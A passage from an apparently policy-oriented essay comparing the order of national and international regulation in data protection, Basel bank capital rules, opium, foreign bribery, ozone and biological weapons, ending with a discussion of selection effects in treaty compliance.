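The US also regulated early, but its Privacy Act of 1974 bound only federal agencies. For companies, Congress wrote rules one sector at a time, starting with credit in 1970 and later adding others such as video rentals and health. The US and Europe had both accepted the OECD's principles, yet they built incompatible systems on them. Their approaches hardened, as Drezner described with genetically modified crops, and neither side persuaded the other to change its basic approach.

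The EU and the United States have relied on arrangements under which American companies promise to follow EU-style principles and the European Commission declares those companies' protection adequate. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first, Safe Harbor, in October 2015 after a complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It annulled the second, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. Both cases were largely about American surveillance. In the second, the Court found that US law did not limit intelligence agencies' access to data strictly enough and gave Europeans no effective remedy. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. The framework depends heavily on an executive order by President Biden, which a later president could revoke.

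A stricter American privacy law for companies would not have saved either arrangement, because the Court objected mainly to what the American government could do. Europe's own law also made agreement harder. The Commission twice accepted terms that the Court then found it had no power to accept. European law had narrowed the range of agreements open to the Commission, which Putnam calls its win-set. This constraint led Washington to offer new limits on surveillance and a new review court after losing the second case, but it also left thousands of companies without a reliable legal basis for their transfers for long periods.

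No data protection treaty covers all the major economies. The negotiators of Convention 108 left the word "European" out of its title to encourage countries outside Europe to join. Several in Africa and Latin America have joined, but the US, China, India and Japan have not. The OECD revised its Guidelines in 2013, but they remain a recommendation.

Even the convention's members have been slow to update it. They opened an amending protocol for signature in October 2018 to create a modernised treaty, Convention 108+. The protocol was to take effect once every party had ratified it or, from October 2023, once 38 had. Moldova became the 34th to ratify on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). The treaty's committee urged members in June 2026 to ratify as soon as possible, but the monthly lists for September, October and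 November, such as the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), show no further ratifications.

Early national laws have not made countries quicker to ratify the update. Of the seven countries that the Council of Europe listed in 1981, only Austria, France and Germany had ratified it by July 2026. Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden had signed but not ratified, and Denmark does not appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. All seven now apply the GDPR, Norway through its membership of the European Economic Area. Their rules are already at least as strict as the protocol's, and data already moves freely among them, so ratifying would change little for their companies.

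## Did the Basel bank capital rules lead or follow national law?

Regulators from twelve countries agreed on the first international rules on bank capital in 1988 and applied them through their own national rules. No parliament ratified the agreement, because it is not a treaty. The US, Britain, France and West Germany already had capital standards by then, so domestic regulation came first in the countries that mattered most to the agreement. Most of the countries that adopted the rules later had no part in writing them, and in those countries the international standard usually came first.

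### What a strict rule costs a bank

A bank gets most of the money it lends from depositors and other lenders. The rest, its capital, comes from its owners. *Basel and the Evolution of Capital Regulation* (2003), a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, explains that regulators care about the proportions because a bank fails if it cannot repay what it borrowed, but its owners can lose money without causing a default. A bank with 100 million in loans and 8 million in capital can lose 8 million before its depositors are in danger.

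Bank owners often want less capital than regulators do. Suppose two banks each lend 100 million at 5.5 percent, pay 5 percent on what they borrow, and have no other costs. The bank in the country with lax rules has 4 million of capital and borrows 96 million. It earns 5.5 million, pays 4.8 million in interest and keeps 0.7 million, which gives its owners a return of 17.5 percent. The bank in the country with strict rules must have 8 million of capital, so it borrows 92 million. It pays 4.6 million in interest and keeps 0.9 million, which gives its owners a return of 11.25 percent.

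To match its rival's return, the strict country's bank would have to charge borrowers 6 percent, and many of them would go to the rival. The gap is smaller in practice because investors accept a lower return from a safer bank, but it doesn't disappear, partly because tax systems usually favour borrowing. A government that tightens its capital rule alone therefore risks driving business to foreign banks, like the lone regulator in the two-state example.

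### How Basel I worked

The 1988 agreement, the Basel Accord or Basel I, required a bank's capital to equal at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a weight that reflected how likely the borrower was to default. American regulators used weights of 0, 20, 50 and 100 percent, with the 20 percent weight mainly for claims on other banks. A bank with company loans, mortgages and the bonds of a qualifying government would make this calculation:

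| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100 million | 100% | 100 million |
| Mortgages | 50 million | 50% | 25 million |
| Government bonds | any amount | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | 125 million |

The bank needs 10 million of capital, which is 8 percent of 125 million. If it replaced half of its company loans with government bonds, its weighted assets would fall to 75 million and it would need only 6 million.

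The American rule before Basel I was simpler. From 1985 a bank needed capital of 5.5 percent of its total assets, however risky they were. If the bank in the table held 50 million of government bonds, it would have needed 11 million of capital, and swapping loans for more bonds would not have reduced that. The rule also left out promises that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as a guarantee of a customer's debt, which Basel I counted.

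A weakness of Basel I was that it gave loans to sound and struggling companies the same 100 percent risk weight, so a bank could lend to a struggling company at a higher rate without needing more capital.

### A committee before a capital rule

In June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and were still waiting for the dollars it owed them in New York. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, had set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It first met in February 1975, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is a bank for central banks and hosts the Committee.)

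The Committee is a network of regulators. Its first agreement, the 1975 Concordat, divided the supervision of a bank's foreign branches between the bank's home country and the country where the branch was, but set no capital ratio. The Committee thus existed six years before the US had numerical capital ratios, and its members spent those years getting to know each other's systems.

Domestic bank regulation came before the Basel Committee, whose members were officials who already supervised banks at home. The US had set minimum amounts of capital since 1864, based on the population of the area each bank served, and Switzerland had required minimum capital ratios since 1934. After the Second World War, American examiners mostly judged each bank's capital case by case. They distrusted formulas because a ratio cannot measure how good a bank's managers or loans are.

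They gave up this approach when banks weakened. According to the FDIC, American banks' capital was consistently below 6 percent of their assets between 1977 and 1982, and for the largest banking companies it fell to 4 percent. In 1981 the federal agencies introduced numerical minimums. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, chose 6 percent for community banks and 5 percent for regional ones. Until 1983 they left out the seventeen largest banks, which did most of the foreign lending. France introduced a risk-based standard in 1979, Britain in 1980 and West Germany in 1985.

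### The American act of 1983

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts on time, and other Latin American countries soon had the same trouble. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the debtor countries, many members objected that the money would rescue the banks. Congress approved it in November 1983, but included the International Lending Supervision Act in the same law.

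The act, which appears in the United States Code's *International Lending Supervision* (2016), requires each federal banking agency to set minimum levels of capital. An agency may treat a bank that falls short as unsound and direct it to follow a plan for raising more. The act settled a legal doubt about how far the 1981 ratios were binding, which arose earlier in 1983 when a federal appeals court overturned an OCC order that a small Texas bank raise its capital.

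Congress also required the agencies to consult foreign supervisors to reach understandings on consistent policies towards international lending. It required the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary to encourage other major banking countries to work towards "maintaining and, where appropriate, strengthening the capital bases" of banks that lend internationally.

Congress thus used one statute to regulate at home and to order American officials to seek agreement abroad. No other national law in these histories links the two so directly. But the debt crisis itself also alarmed the Basel Committee, so the act may not have caused the Basel Accord. The BIS says that Committee members resolved in the early 1980s to stop capital standards from eroding and to measure capital in more similar ways, and they might have tried this without an American statute.

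### Two countries, then twelve

The American agencies agreed on a uniform ratio in 1985 and published proposals for a risk-based one in January 1986. Later that year they began talks with the Bank of England. On 8 January 1987, after three months of meetings in Washington and London, the two sides announced a common system. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) describes it as similar in many respects to the existing British system and the American proposals of 1986. The common system also drew on two years of work in the Basel Committee.

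Both countries had to change their rules. Britain would drop its 150 and 200 percent weights on property and some other assets, and the US would add a risk-based test to its flat ratio. They also agreed on how to count a bank's promises to lend in future. An undrawn credit line of more than five years would count as half a loan, one of between one and five years as a quarter, and one the bank formally reviewed every year as a tenth.

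The two governments wanted others to join. The main stated aim of the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) is convergence among countries with major banking centres. In its notice, the Bank of England hoped that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow. Banks and others had until 16 April to comment.

A wider agreement replaced the two-country system before it could take effect on its own. On 10 December 1987 American regulators released a framework that twelve countries had jointly developed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies will seek public comment on a proposed framework for risk-based capital* (1987). The Group of Ten governors approved the final version in July 1988. The OCC published its rule on 27 January 1989 and gave national banks until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio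 of 8 percent.

The strict version of the sequencing claim holds on the four-date test. Several major states had numerical capital standards between 1979 and 1983, and the first international capital rule took effect between 1989 and 1992. Much of the international rule's content also came from national rules. Britain had used risk weights since 1980, and the OCC traces much of the new ratio's design to one the Federal Reserve devised in the 1950s.

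The order was less clear in the United States, which regulated bank capital before 1989 but with a flat ratio. American regulators had studied the French, British and West German rules before proposing their own risk weights, but the binding US rule on risk-weighted capital came after the accord and implemented it.

### Why did they agree?

Political scientists disagree about what drove the accord, and their answers have different implications for whether national law was necessary.

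Ethan Kapstein explains the Basel accord as a shared solution to a common problem. Banks in many countries had too little capital, and a failure in one could spread to others, but each government feared that strict rules would drive business away. Regulators came to understand the problem in similar ways, and the US and Britain took the lead. The Basel Committee's long preparation fits this account. If Kapstein is right, the accord did not strictly need earlier national laws, since falling capital was a danger with or without them. The laws would still have helped by showing that risk weights could work.

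The account explains the timing less well. Committee members had worried about bank capital since the early 1980s but still had no common standard at the end of 1986. They published their standard eleven months after the US and Britain announced theirs.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted to shift costs onto foreign rivals. Voters resented funding the IMF and wanted stricter control of banks, while the banks complained that stricter rules would help their competitors. An international standard could satisfy both groups by making other countries' banks, above all Japanese ones, raise capital too. Japanese banks had little capital and cheap funding, and during the 1980s they captured more than a third of international lending.

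Japan had little reason to accept a rule that would cost its banks more than others. Oatley and Nabors say that agreement came only after the US used its financial market power to rule out the status quo. The US accord with Britain made this pressure credible because the two countries had the world's most important international banking centres. Banks that wanted to operate in New York and London might have had to meet the joint standard whether or not their governments had agreed to it. Japan then had to choose between joining and being left outside, which was worse than having no agreement at all.

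The speed of the agreement supports this account, but its final terms fit less well. Japan won the right for banks to count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital, which made the rule much easier for Japanese banks to meet because Japanese share prices were rising fast. Either the US did not want to hurt Japanese banks as much as this account implies, or it lacked the power to insist on stricter terms.

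David Singer's explanation focuses on regulators, whom legislators blame when banks fail and banks blame when strict rules help foreign competitors. A regulator can sometimes find a rule that both will tolerate. When a crisis makes legislators demand stricter rules and foreign competition makes banks less willing to accept them, there may be no domestic rule that satisfies both, so the regulator tries to get other countries to adopt the same rules.

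This fits the United States and Britain, the two countries that led. American bank failures were rising, and Congress had just passed the 1983 act. In Britain, members of Parliament had heavily criticized the Bank of England's 1984 rescue of Johnson Matthey Bankers. The Bank of England attributed the joint proposal to growing demands for convergence from banks with international business. Such demands are the other half of Singer's account. Japan had had few bank failures, so its regulators had less reason to lead.

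Singer disagrees with Oatley and Nabors over whether regulators or elected politicians were in charge. The 1983 act supports the view that politicians were, since Congress ordered regulators to seek international agreement. But the act let the regulators decide what to propose, and they took three years to start the talks with Britain that led to the accord.

Both explanations imply that national regulation was a major cause of the accord. American banks had more reason to want stricter rules for Japanese banks once they faced stricter rules themselves. This is another example of DeSombre's alliance of Baptists and bootleggers. The Basel Committee's stated reasons for a multinational accord also included competitive inequality caused by differences in national capital requirements. As with data protection, national rules helped create the problem that the agreement had to solve.

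Without the American rules of 1981 to 1985, the accord would probably have come later, and perhaps in a weaker form. It might still have come, because the debt crisis would have threatened banks in every member country anyway.

### Countries that adopted rules they had not written

The Committee wrote Basel I for internationally active banks in its members' countries, but the BIS says that virtually all countries with such banks eventually introduced it. More than 100 jurisdictions took up its 2004 successor, Basel II, according to *International banking regulation*. Yet the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership* (2001) still listed members from only thirteen countries, all in Europe or North America except Japan. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people long regarded the Committee as a private club for leading central bankers.

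India's central bank adopted the 8 percent minimum in 1992, and China put it into its commercial banking law in 1995, though neither country joined the Basel Committee until 2009. The international rule clearly shaped these national ones, since two countries acting separately might both have required more capital but would hardly have chosen the same ratio and similar risk weights. China's large state banks still fell well short of the minimum for years.

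Non-members had several reasons to adopt the standard. Foreign regulators and lenders took it as a sign that a bank was sound, so a bank that met it could borrow and open branches abroad more easily. Copying a tested rule also took less work than designing one. In 1997, after a request from the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich economies, the Committee published 25 principles for effective banking supervision, which it had developed with other supervisors. The IMF and the World Bank then used these principles to assess countries' banking systems.

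These countries already had banking laws and officials who licensed banks, and the new ratio added to an existing system, as new ICAO standards usually do in aviation. A country with no bank regulator could have copied the 8 percent rule into its laws but could not have checked whether a bank met it. So even here, some domestic regulation came before the international standard, although the capital rule did not.

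The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its Charter commits them to implementing its standards in full for their internationally active banks, but the standards are not legally binding. Neither are those of the Financial Stability Board, a newer body that some people propose as a model for AI.

### Basel III and the unfinished American rules

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 exposed banks with far too little capital, and this time the main agreement came before the national laws that carried it out. The Committee published Basel III in December 2010, a month after leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed its main standards. It required banks to have more capital from shareholders and enough cash to survive 30 days of stress. It also added a leverage ratio, a minimum capital requirement that ignores risk weights. Basel I had left out this kind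 of rule, but the US had kept one in national law since the 1980s.

American regulators announced their final rules for this part of Basel III in July 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Implementation of the Basel Capital Regulatory Framework*. The Basel standards used credit ratings to weigh some assets, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to find other measures of risk, so they could not adopt the international standard as written.

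The Committee checks whether its members carry out what they agree. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed every member jurisdiction's risk-based capital rules, and the BIS reports that many members brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews. Longer-standing members did not necessarily get better grades. In 2013 the Committee rated China, which had been a member for only four years, compliant. In 2014 it rated the US largely compliant and the EU, which includes several founding members, materially non-compliant. These grades measure the written rules, and enforcement may be more or less strict.

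In December 2017 the Committee finished Basel III with revised risk weights and limits on how far banks can use their own models to reduce the capital they need. The American agencies supported the agreement the same day. Mondaq's *US banking agencies support conclusion of reforms to international capital standards* reported that the standards were due to take effect in January 2022. The Committee later moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic.

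The US missed both dates. In July 2023 its regulators proposed rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent, and banks campaigned hard against them. A revised plan in 2024 would have cut the increase to 9 percent for the most important banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), but the agencies did not finish that plan either. In December 2025 nearly all Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily, according to the committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025).

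In March 2026, the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, had set out the plan a week earlier. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), she said it would bring the US closer to fulfilling its commitment to the 2017 agreement. The plan also departs from the Basel text in places. For credit cards and similar business, for example, banks could subtract costs from fee income when calculating one of the requirements, whereas the Basel standard counts the two separately.

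Bowman expected the Basel III proposal alone to slightly raise capital requirements for the largest banks. Combined with a separate proposal to reduce the extra capital required of the most important banks, it would slightly lower them. The US can therefore adopt most of the international method while requiring slightly less capital from its largest banks than before.

The delay has affected other countries. The EU applied most of the 2017 standards from January 2025 but postponed the part on trading, largely because it did not know what the US would do. So the fear of regulating alone returned even though every major regulator had agreed to the same text. An agreement can reduce that fear only to the extent that each government expects the others to carry it out.

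On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The vote would come nine years after the American agencies endorsed the agreement, and banks may then need more time to comply. The March proposal set no deadline for compliance (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The regulators had legal power over bank capital throughout those nine years, but they lacked a version of the rules that could survive opposition from banks and Congress.

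## Do other agreements show the same order?

Chemical weapons, aviation, data protection and bank capital make a small sample, and an unrepresentative one because all four ended in agreements. Adding opium, foreign bribery, the ozone layer and biological weapons makes the sample larger but no more representative, since these ended in agreements too.

### Opium

In the early twentieth century the US campaigned abroad for controls on opium that it barely had at home. Before 1909, federal opium law included little more than an 1890 act on making smoking opium, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Manufacture of Smoking Opium* mentions. The US had taken over the Philippines from Spain, along with a serious opium problem. According to the New York Academy of Medicine's *"FEAR Narcotic Drugs!" The Passage of the Harrison Act*, an American missionary, Charles Henry Brent, convened a commission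 in 1903 that recommended international control. President Theodore Roosevelt then called a conference in Shanghai, partly to improve relations with China. It met in February 1909, and on February 9 Congress banned imports of opium for smoking. The US State Department traces the ban to American officials' investigations before the conference.

A second conference met in The Hague from 1 December 1911 to 23 January 1912, according to Wright, Bryce and Kollen's *Report to the Secretary of State on the Second International Opium Conference*. The conference produced a convention that required parties to control the making and sale of opium, morphine and cocaine. Congress passed the Harrison Act in December 1914, which made dealers register with the tax authorities, pay a small tax and record their sales on official forms.

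Congress had two reasons for the act. The Senate Finance Committee's *Registration of Persons Dealing in Opium* (1914) argued that the US was bound to legislate "even though there were no real domestic need", but also that the need was desperate. The US imported over 400,000 pounds of opium a year for 90 million people, while Germany imported about 17,000 pounds for 60 million. Most states already required a prescription for narcotics but could not control imports or interstate trade.

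Some historians think American officials wanted the treaty partly so that Congress would pass the law. Chestnut Health Systems' *The Early Criminalization of Narcotic Addiction* quotes John Kramer's suggestion that the Hague convention was organised "so that the Harrison Act could be passed". David Musto suggests that Brent and Hamilton Wright, the American opium commissioner, built an international framework that would oblige the US to act at home. This resembles Putnam's account of the Bonn summit, where leaders used foreign commitments to get stalled measures adopted. In *United States v. Jin Fuey Moy* (1916), government lawyers argued before the US Supreme Court that Congress had passed the act to carry out the convention, but the Court treated the act as a tax law and ruled against them.

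The country that pushed hardest for the opium agreement had very little national law on opium, but other essential countries had already legislated. Britain had restricted who could sell opium in 1868, and China had ordered an end to opium smoking in 1906. The opium case therefore does not disprove the strict version of the sequencing claim.

### Foreign bribery

In 1977 the US became the first country to ban its companies from bribing foreign officials, through the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The law followed the Watergate hearings, which led investigators to secret corporate payments at home and abroad. The aircraft maker Lockheed alone had paid officials over $100 million. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, finds that senators worried most about the Cold War, since bribes by American firms discredited friendly governments and made capitalism look corrupt. As in the two-state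 example, the US saw a large benefit in regulating, regardless of what other countries did.

Congress had hoped for an agreement from the start. In 1975 the Senate unanimously called for trade negotiators to seek rules against bribery, and in 1976 a Senate report said that the US should not wait for a convention before acting. Several senators expected the statute to give the US more leverage abroad. The agreement took another twenty years. Talks at the United Nations failed because of Cold War politics and a dispute over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Most other rich countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes into the 1990s.

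American companies complained that they were losing business to rivals who could bribe. Some wanted Congress to repeal the act, while others, notably General Electric, wanted foreign governments to adopt similar rules. Congress asked for a treaty again in 1988. By the mid-1990s, European governments faced bribery scandals of their own, and the World Bank had stopped treating corruption as a political matter outside its remit. Members of the OECD and five other countries signed a convention in December 1997, and it took effect in February 1999.

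Brewster argues that the treaty would almost certainly not exist without the American statute. The law kept companies and Congress pressing for an agreement, though the scandals and the new economic evidence were probably necessary too.

The convention then changed how the US enforced its own law. American authorities brought 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and 428 between 1997 and 2016. Before the convention, they had held back to avoid handicapping American firms. Afterwards they could also pursue foreign competitors, with help from their governments, and by 2016 foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest penalties. A 2002 law against corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new tools, so the convention does not explain the whole increase in cases. Congress also had to widen the act to fit the convention. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Combating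 Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1998), the changes included extending the act to foreigners who commit the offence on American soil and to bribes paid to officials of international organisations.

The US had a bribery statute for twenty years before other countries agreed to similar rules, but it began enforcing the statute seriously only after they did. Bribery is therefore a weaker example of domestic regulation coming first than the dates alone suggest. The fear of regulating alone also persists. In February 2025 President Trump paused new enforcement, arguing that the act put American companies at a disadvantage, and the Justice Department resumed it on narrower terms that June.

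### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The state of Oregon soon banned them in aerosols. Sweden was the first country to order a ban, on 23 January 1978, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). American agencies ordered one that March, and it took effect before Sweden's. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), a press release from the US environmental agency, says that American factories had to stop making the gases for most sprays that October, while Sweden's ban would start the following June. Governments had already met in Washington in April 1977 to discuss controls.

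The American ban was easier to adopt because many consumers and companies had already given up CFC sprays. It still hurt producers. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that US manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while European governments rejected the American approach and let their own companies keep selling. In 1980 the EPA proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs, but the plan stalled as scientists lowered their estimates of the damage and the Reagan administration took office.

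In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to expect strict American regulation and in September 1986 announced its support for international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it also saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company could sell substitutes for five to ten times the price, but only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. This was another alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, and the threat of a new national law did more to create it than the law already in force.

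Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The US issued rules to carry it out in August 1988, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). National and international rules then tightened in turn. The parties agreed in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and Congress wrote a similar timetable into law that November. In 1992 President Bush announced that the US would stop by the end of 1995, and the parties adopted almost the same date that November. Most countries passed their phase-out laws after the treaty.

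### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the American programme to defensive research, by executive decision rather than by law. Negotiations had already begun, since Britain had introduced a draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July, according to CBW Events. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon endorsed the British draft, which until then only Canada had supported. The American decision probably made the treaty possible, but it bound no company or private citizen.

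The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. Britain passed its criminal law on biological weapons in February 1974, before it ratified, as the copy in Jersey Law's *Biological Weapons Act 1974 (Jersey) Order 1974* (1974) shows. The US ratified without such a law. In a letter to supporters, the American senator Kohl (1989) wrote that people had first considered one in 1973, and that several countries read the convention as requiring it. The US Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) became law only on 22 May 1990. Its stated purposes are to implement the convention and to protect the country from biological terrorism.

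No major state seems to have had a law against making biological weapons when negotiators settled the text of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is therefore a second counterexample to the strict claim that domestic regulation must come first, and a clearer one than the early bans on gas because it prohibits possession as well as use. But it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after ratifying it. An earlier Soviet criminal law would hardly have stopped a programme that the government itself was running.

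### Eight cases side by side

| Case | First national law in a major state | First international principle | First operative international rule | Spread of national law | Who moved first | Main direction of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1984 for exports, 1985 for old stocks | 1899 | 1900 for gas shells, 1997 for possession and industry | From 1994 | No single state | Treaty to law |
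| Aviation | 1911 | 1919, after a failed draft in 1910 | 1922 | Mostly 1920s | Britain and France | Treaty to law, with exceptions such as noise |
| Data protection | 1977 | 1973 | 1985 | From the 1980s | Sweden, then West Germany | Law to treaty, then to other countries' laws |
| Bank capital | 1979 | Early 1980s | 1989 to 1992 | 1990s | France, Britain and the US | Law to standard, then to other countries' laws |
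| Opium | 1868 | 1909 | 1915, for a few countries | 1914 to the 1920s | Britain and China at home, the US abroad | Treaty to law, at least in the US |
| Foreign bribery | 1977 | 1976 | 1999 | From 1998 | US | Law to treaty, then to enforcement and other countries' laws |
| Ozone | 1978 | 1985 | 1989 | From 1988 | Sweden and the US | Law to treaty, then to other countries' laws |
| Biological weapons | 1974 | 1925 | 1928 for use, 1975 for possession | From 1974 | Britain (draft treaty), the US (renunciation) | Treaty to law |

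Some of these dates are debatable. The 1976 principle on bribery, for example, is one line of policy in a broad OECD declaration on multinational companies, and the 1985 ozone agreement is a framework convention that sets no limits on any chemical.

If we date the ban on each weapon from the first rule against using it, national law came before the operative international rule in six of the eight cases. It came before the first international principle in only four (aviation, bank capital, opium and ozone). So the historical version of the sequencing claim holds in most of these cases if "agreement" means a rule in force, but in only half if it means a shared principle.

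The early national laws were also often much narrower than the agreements that followed. Britain's aviation act of 1911 was one example. Another was the American ozone rule of 1978, which covered spray cans but not refrigerators. The early laws supplied much of the agreement's content only for bribery, bank capital and data protection.

### What predicts the order?

The best predictor of the order is whether the rule binds governments or firms. In both cases where an international rule took effect before any comparable national law, the rule banned weapons that armies held. In the six cases about private conduct, at least one important country had legislated first, although the earlier laws on opium and aviation had little influence on the treaties. The pattern is also partly true by definition, since a government's orders to its own army do not count as domestic regulation.

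Whether a regulator already existed explains the order almost as well. American bank supervisors could set capital ratios in 1981 without waiting for a new agency, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, had uncovered many of the foreign bribes before Congress banned them. For ozone, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission noted that the Food and Drug Administration already regulated about 85 percent of the products that used CFC propellants. By contrast, no government had an established aviation authority when the 1910 conference met, and the US had no federal narcotics agency before the Hague convention. Data protection is an exception, since Hesse and Sweden passed laws that created new regulators. An existing regulator makes it easier to legislate early, but a determined legislature can do so without one.

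The cost of acting alone predicts the order badly, although by the logic of the two-state example it should matter a great deal. The US regulated bribery, bank capital and aerosols without waiting for an international agreement, and its firms complained about all three. The government kept the cost of the bribery act down by rarely enforcing it, and companies were already abandoning CFC sprays. For banks, Congress told officials to seek foreign agreement at the same time. The cost better predicts what happens after a country regulates alone. In all three cases, some of the affected firms, or politicians worried about them, pressed for other countries to follow.

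Market dominance also helps explain whether a rule spreads more than whether domestic or international rules come first. The EU could withhold data, and the US and Britain together could threaten to cut off access to the main banking centres. But American economic weight did not produce a bribery treaty for twenty years, perhaps because the bribes went to officials in third countries, where denying access to the American market was little use. It also did not get Europe to give up CFC aerosols. In the opium case, the US led the diplomacy although British India was the far more important exporter. Very unequal stakes can even obstruct an agreement. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on earlier research to warn that centralised regimes for new technologies tend to be hard to build when a few states have much more at stake than the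 rest.

Disasters and scandals played a part in most of the cases, pushing governments toward national law in some and international action in others. Watergate led to a national law on bribery, and the ozone hole led to a treaty. The response did not consistently depend on whether the problem was domestic or shared. Iraq's gas attacks led first to separate national export licences. In banking, the failure of one German bank led to an international committee, while a debt crisis that threatened banks in many countries led to an American statute. A disaster seems to speed up whatever governments are already equipped to do.

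### Failures that the table leaves out

Eight cases are too few to show which of these factors matters. Five yes-or-no factors have 32 possible combinations, so most do not appear in the table. The cases also aren't independent, because the US played a large part in nearly all of them. An American habit of legislating early could be mistaken for a general pattern in international politics.

The bigger problem is that the table includes only cases that ended in an agreement. Suppose that countries regulate 100 technologies at home, and 10 of these later get a treaty. They leave another 20 unregulated, and 4 of these get a treaty. A technology with national law then has a 10 percent chance of a treaty, and one without has a 20 percent chance. But national law came first in 10 of the 14 treaties, or 71 percent, so someone who studied only the treaties might conclude that national law makes a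 treaty more likely. These numbers are invented, but the eight cases cannot rule out a similar pattern.

Human cloning is a case that the table leaves out. Germany, Japan and Britain had banned reproductive cloning by the end of 2001, the year France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against it. Nearly every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. The talks broke down over whether to also ban cloning for medical research, which Britain's law allowed under licence, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The national bans were not enough to produce a treaty, and the differences between national laws may have made one harder to reach.

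## Do states sign only what they already practise?

National law came before the operative international rule in six of the eight cases, perhaps because governments mostly agree to do what they already do. If so, good compliance with treaties is weak evidence of what treaties achieve, and there is some support for the historical version of the claim that domestic regulation has to come first.

Suppose a treaty bans a practice that 40 out of 100 states have already given up. Those 40 sign, and the other 60 carry on as before. The treaty has changed nothing, but it looks like a complete success because every signatory complies and no other state does. This selection effect arises because states choose whether to sign, and their reasons for signing also explain how they behave.

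Compliance figures can also hide a real effect. Suppose that 10 of the 40 states gave up the practice the year before they signed, only because they wanted to join. The treaty changed their conduct, but comparing conduct on the day of signing with conduct afterwards would show no difference. Or suppose that 12 of the 40 would resume the practice in a later recession, but the treaty stops 8 of them. The other 4 resume it and compliance falls to 90 percent, even though the treaty has more effect than it did when compliance was perfect.

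Measuring a treaty's effect requires estimating what its members would have done without it. Researchers disagree about how to do this because nobody can observe what would have happened.

### Easy promises

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had argued that states usually keep their treaties, that most breaches come from vague texts or weak administration, and that help therefore works better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that the orchestras in her district make few mistakes, even though the board has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

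Governments can also choose agreements that require little change. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and shallow if it does not. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Deeper cuts benefit both countries, but the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit. To protect a 5 percent cut, each country has to threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it forever can protect a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but as in the two-state example, a treaty that requires more change needs a stronger threat to enforce it.

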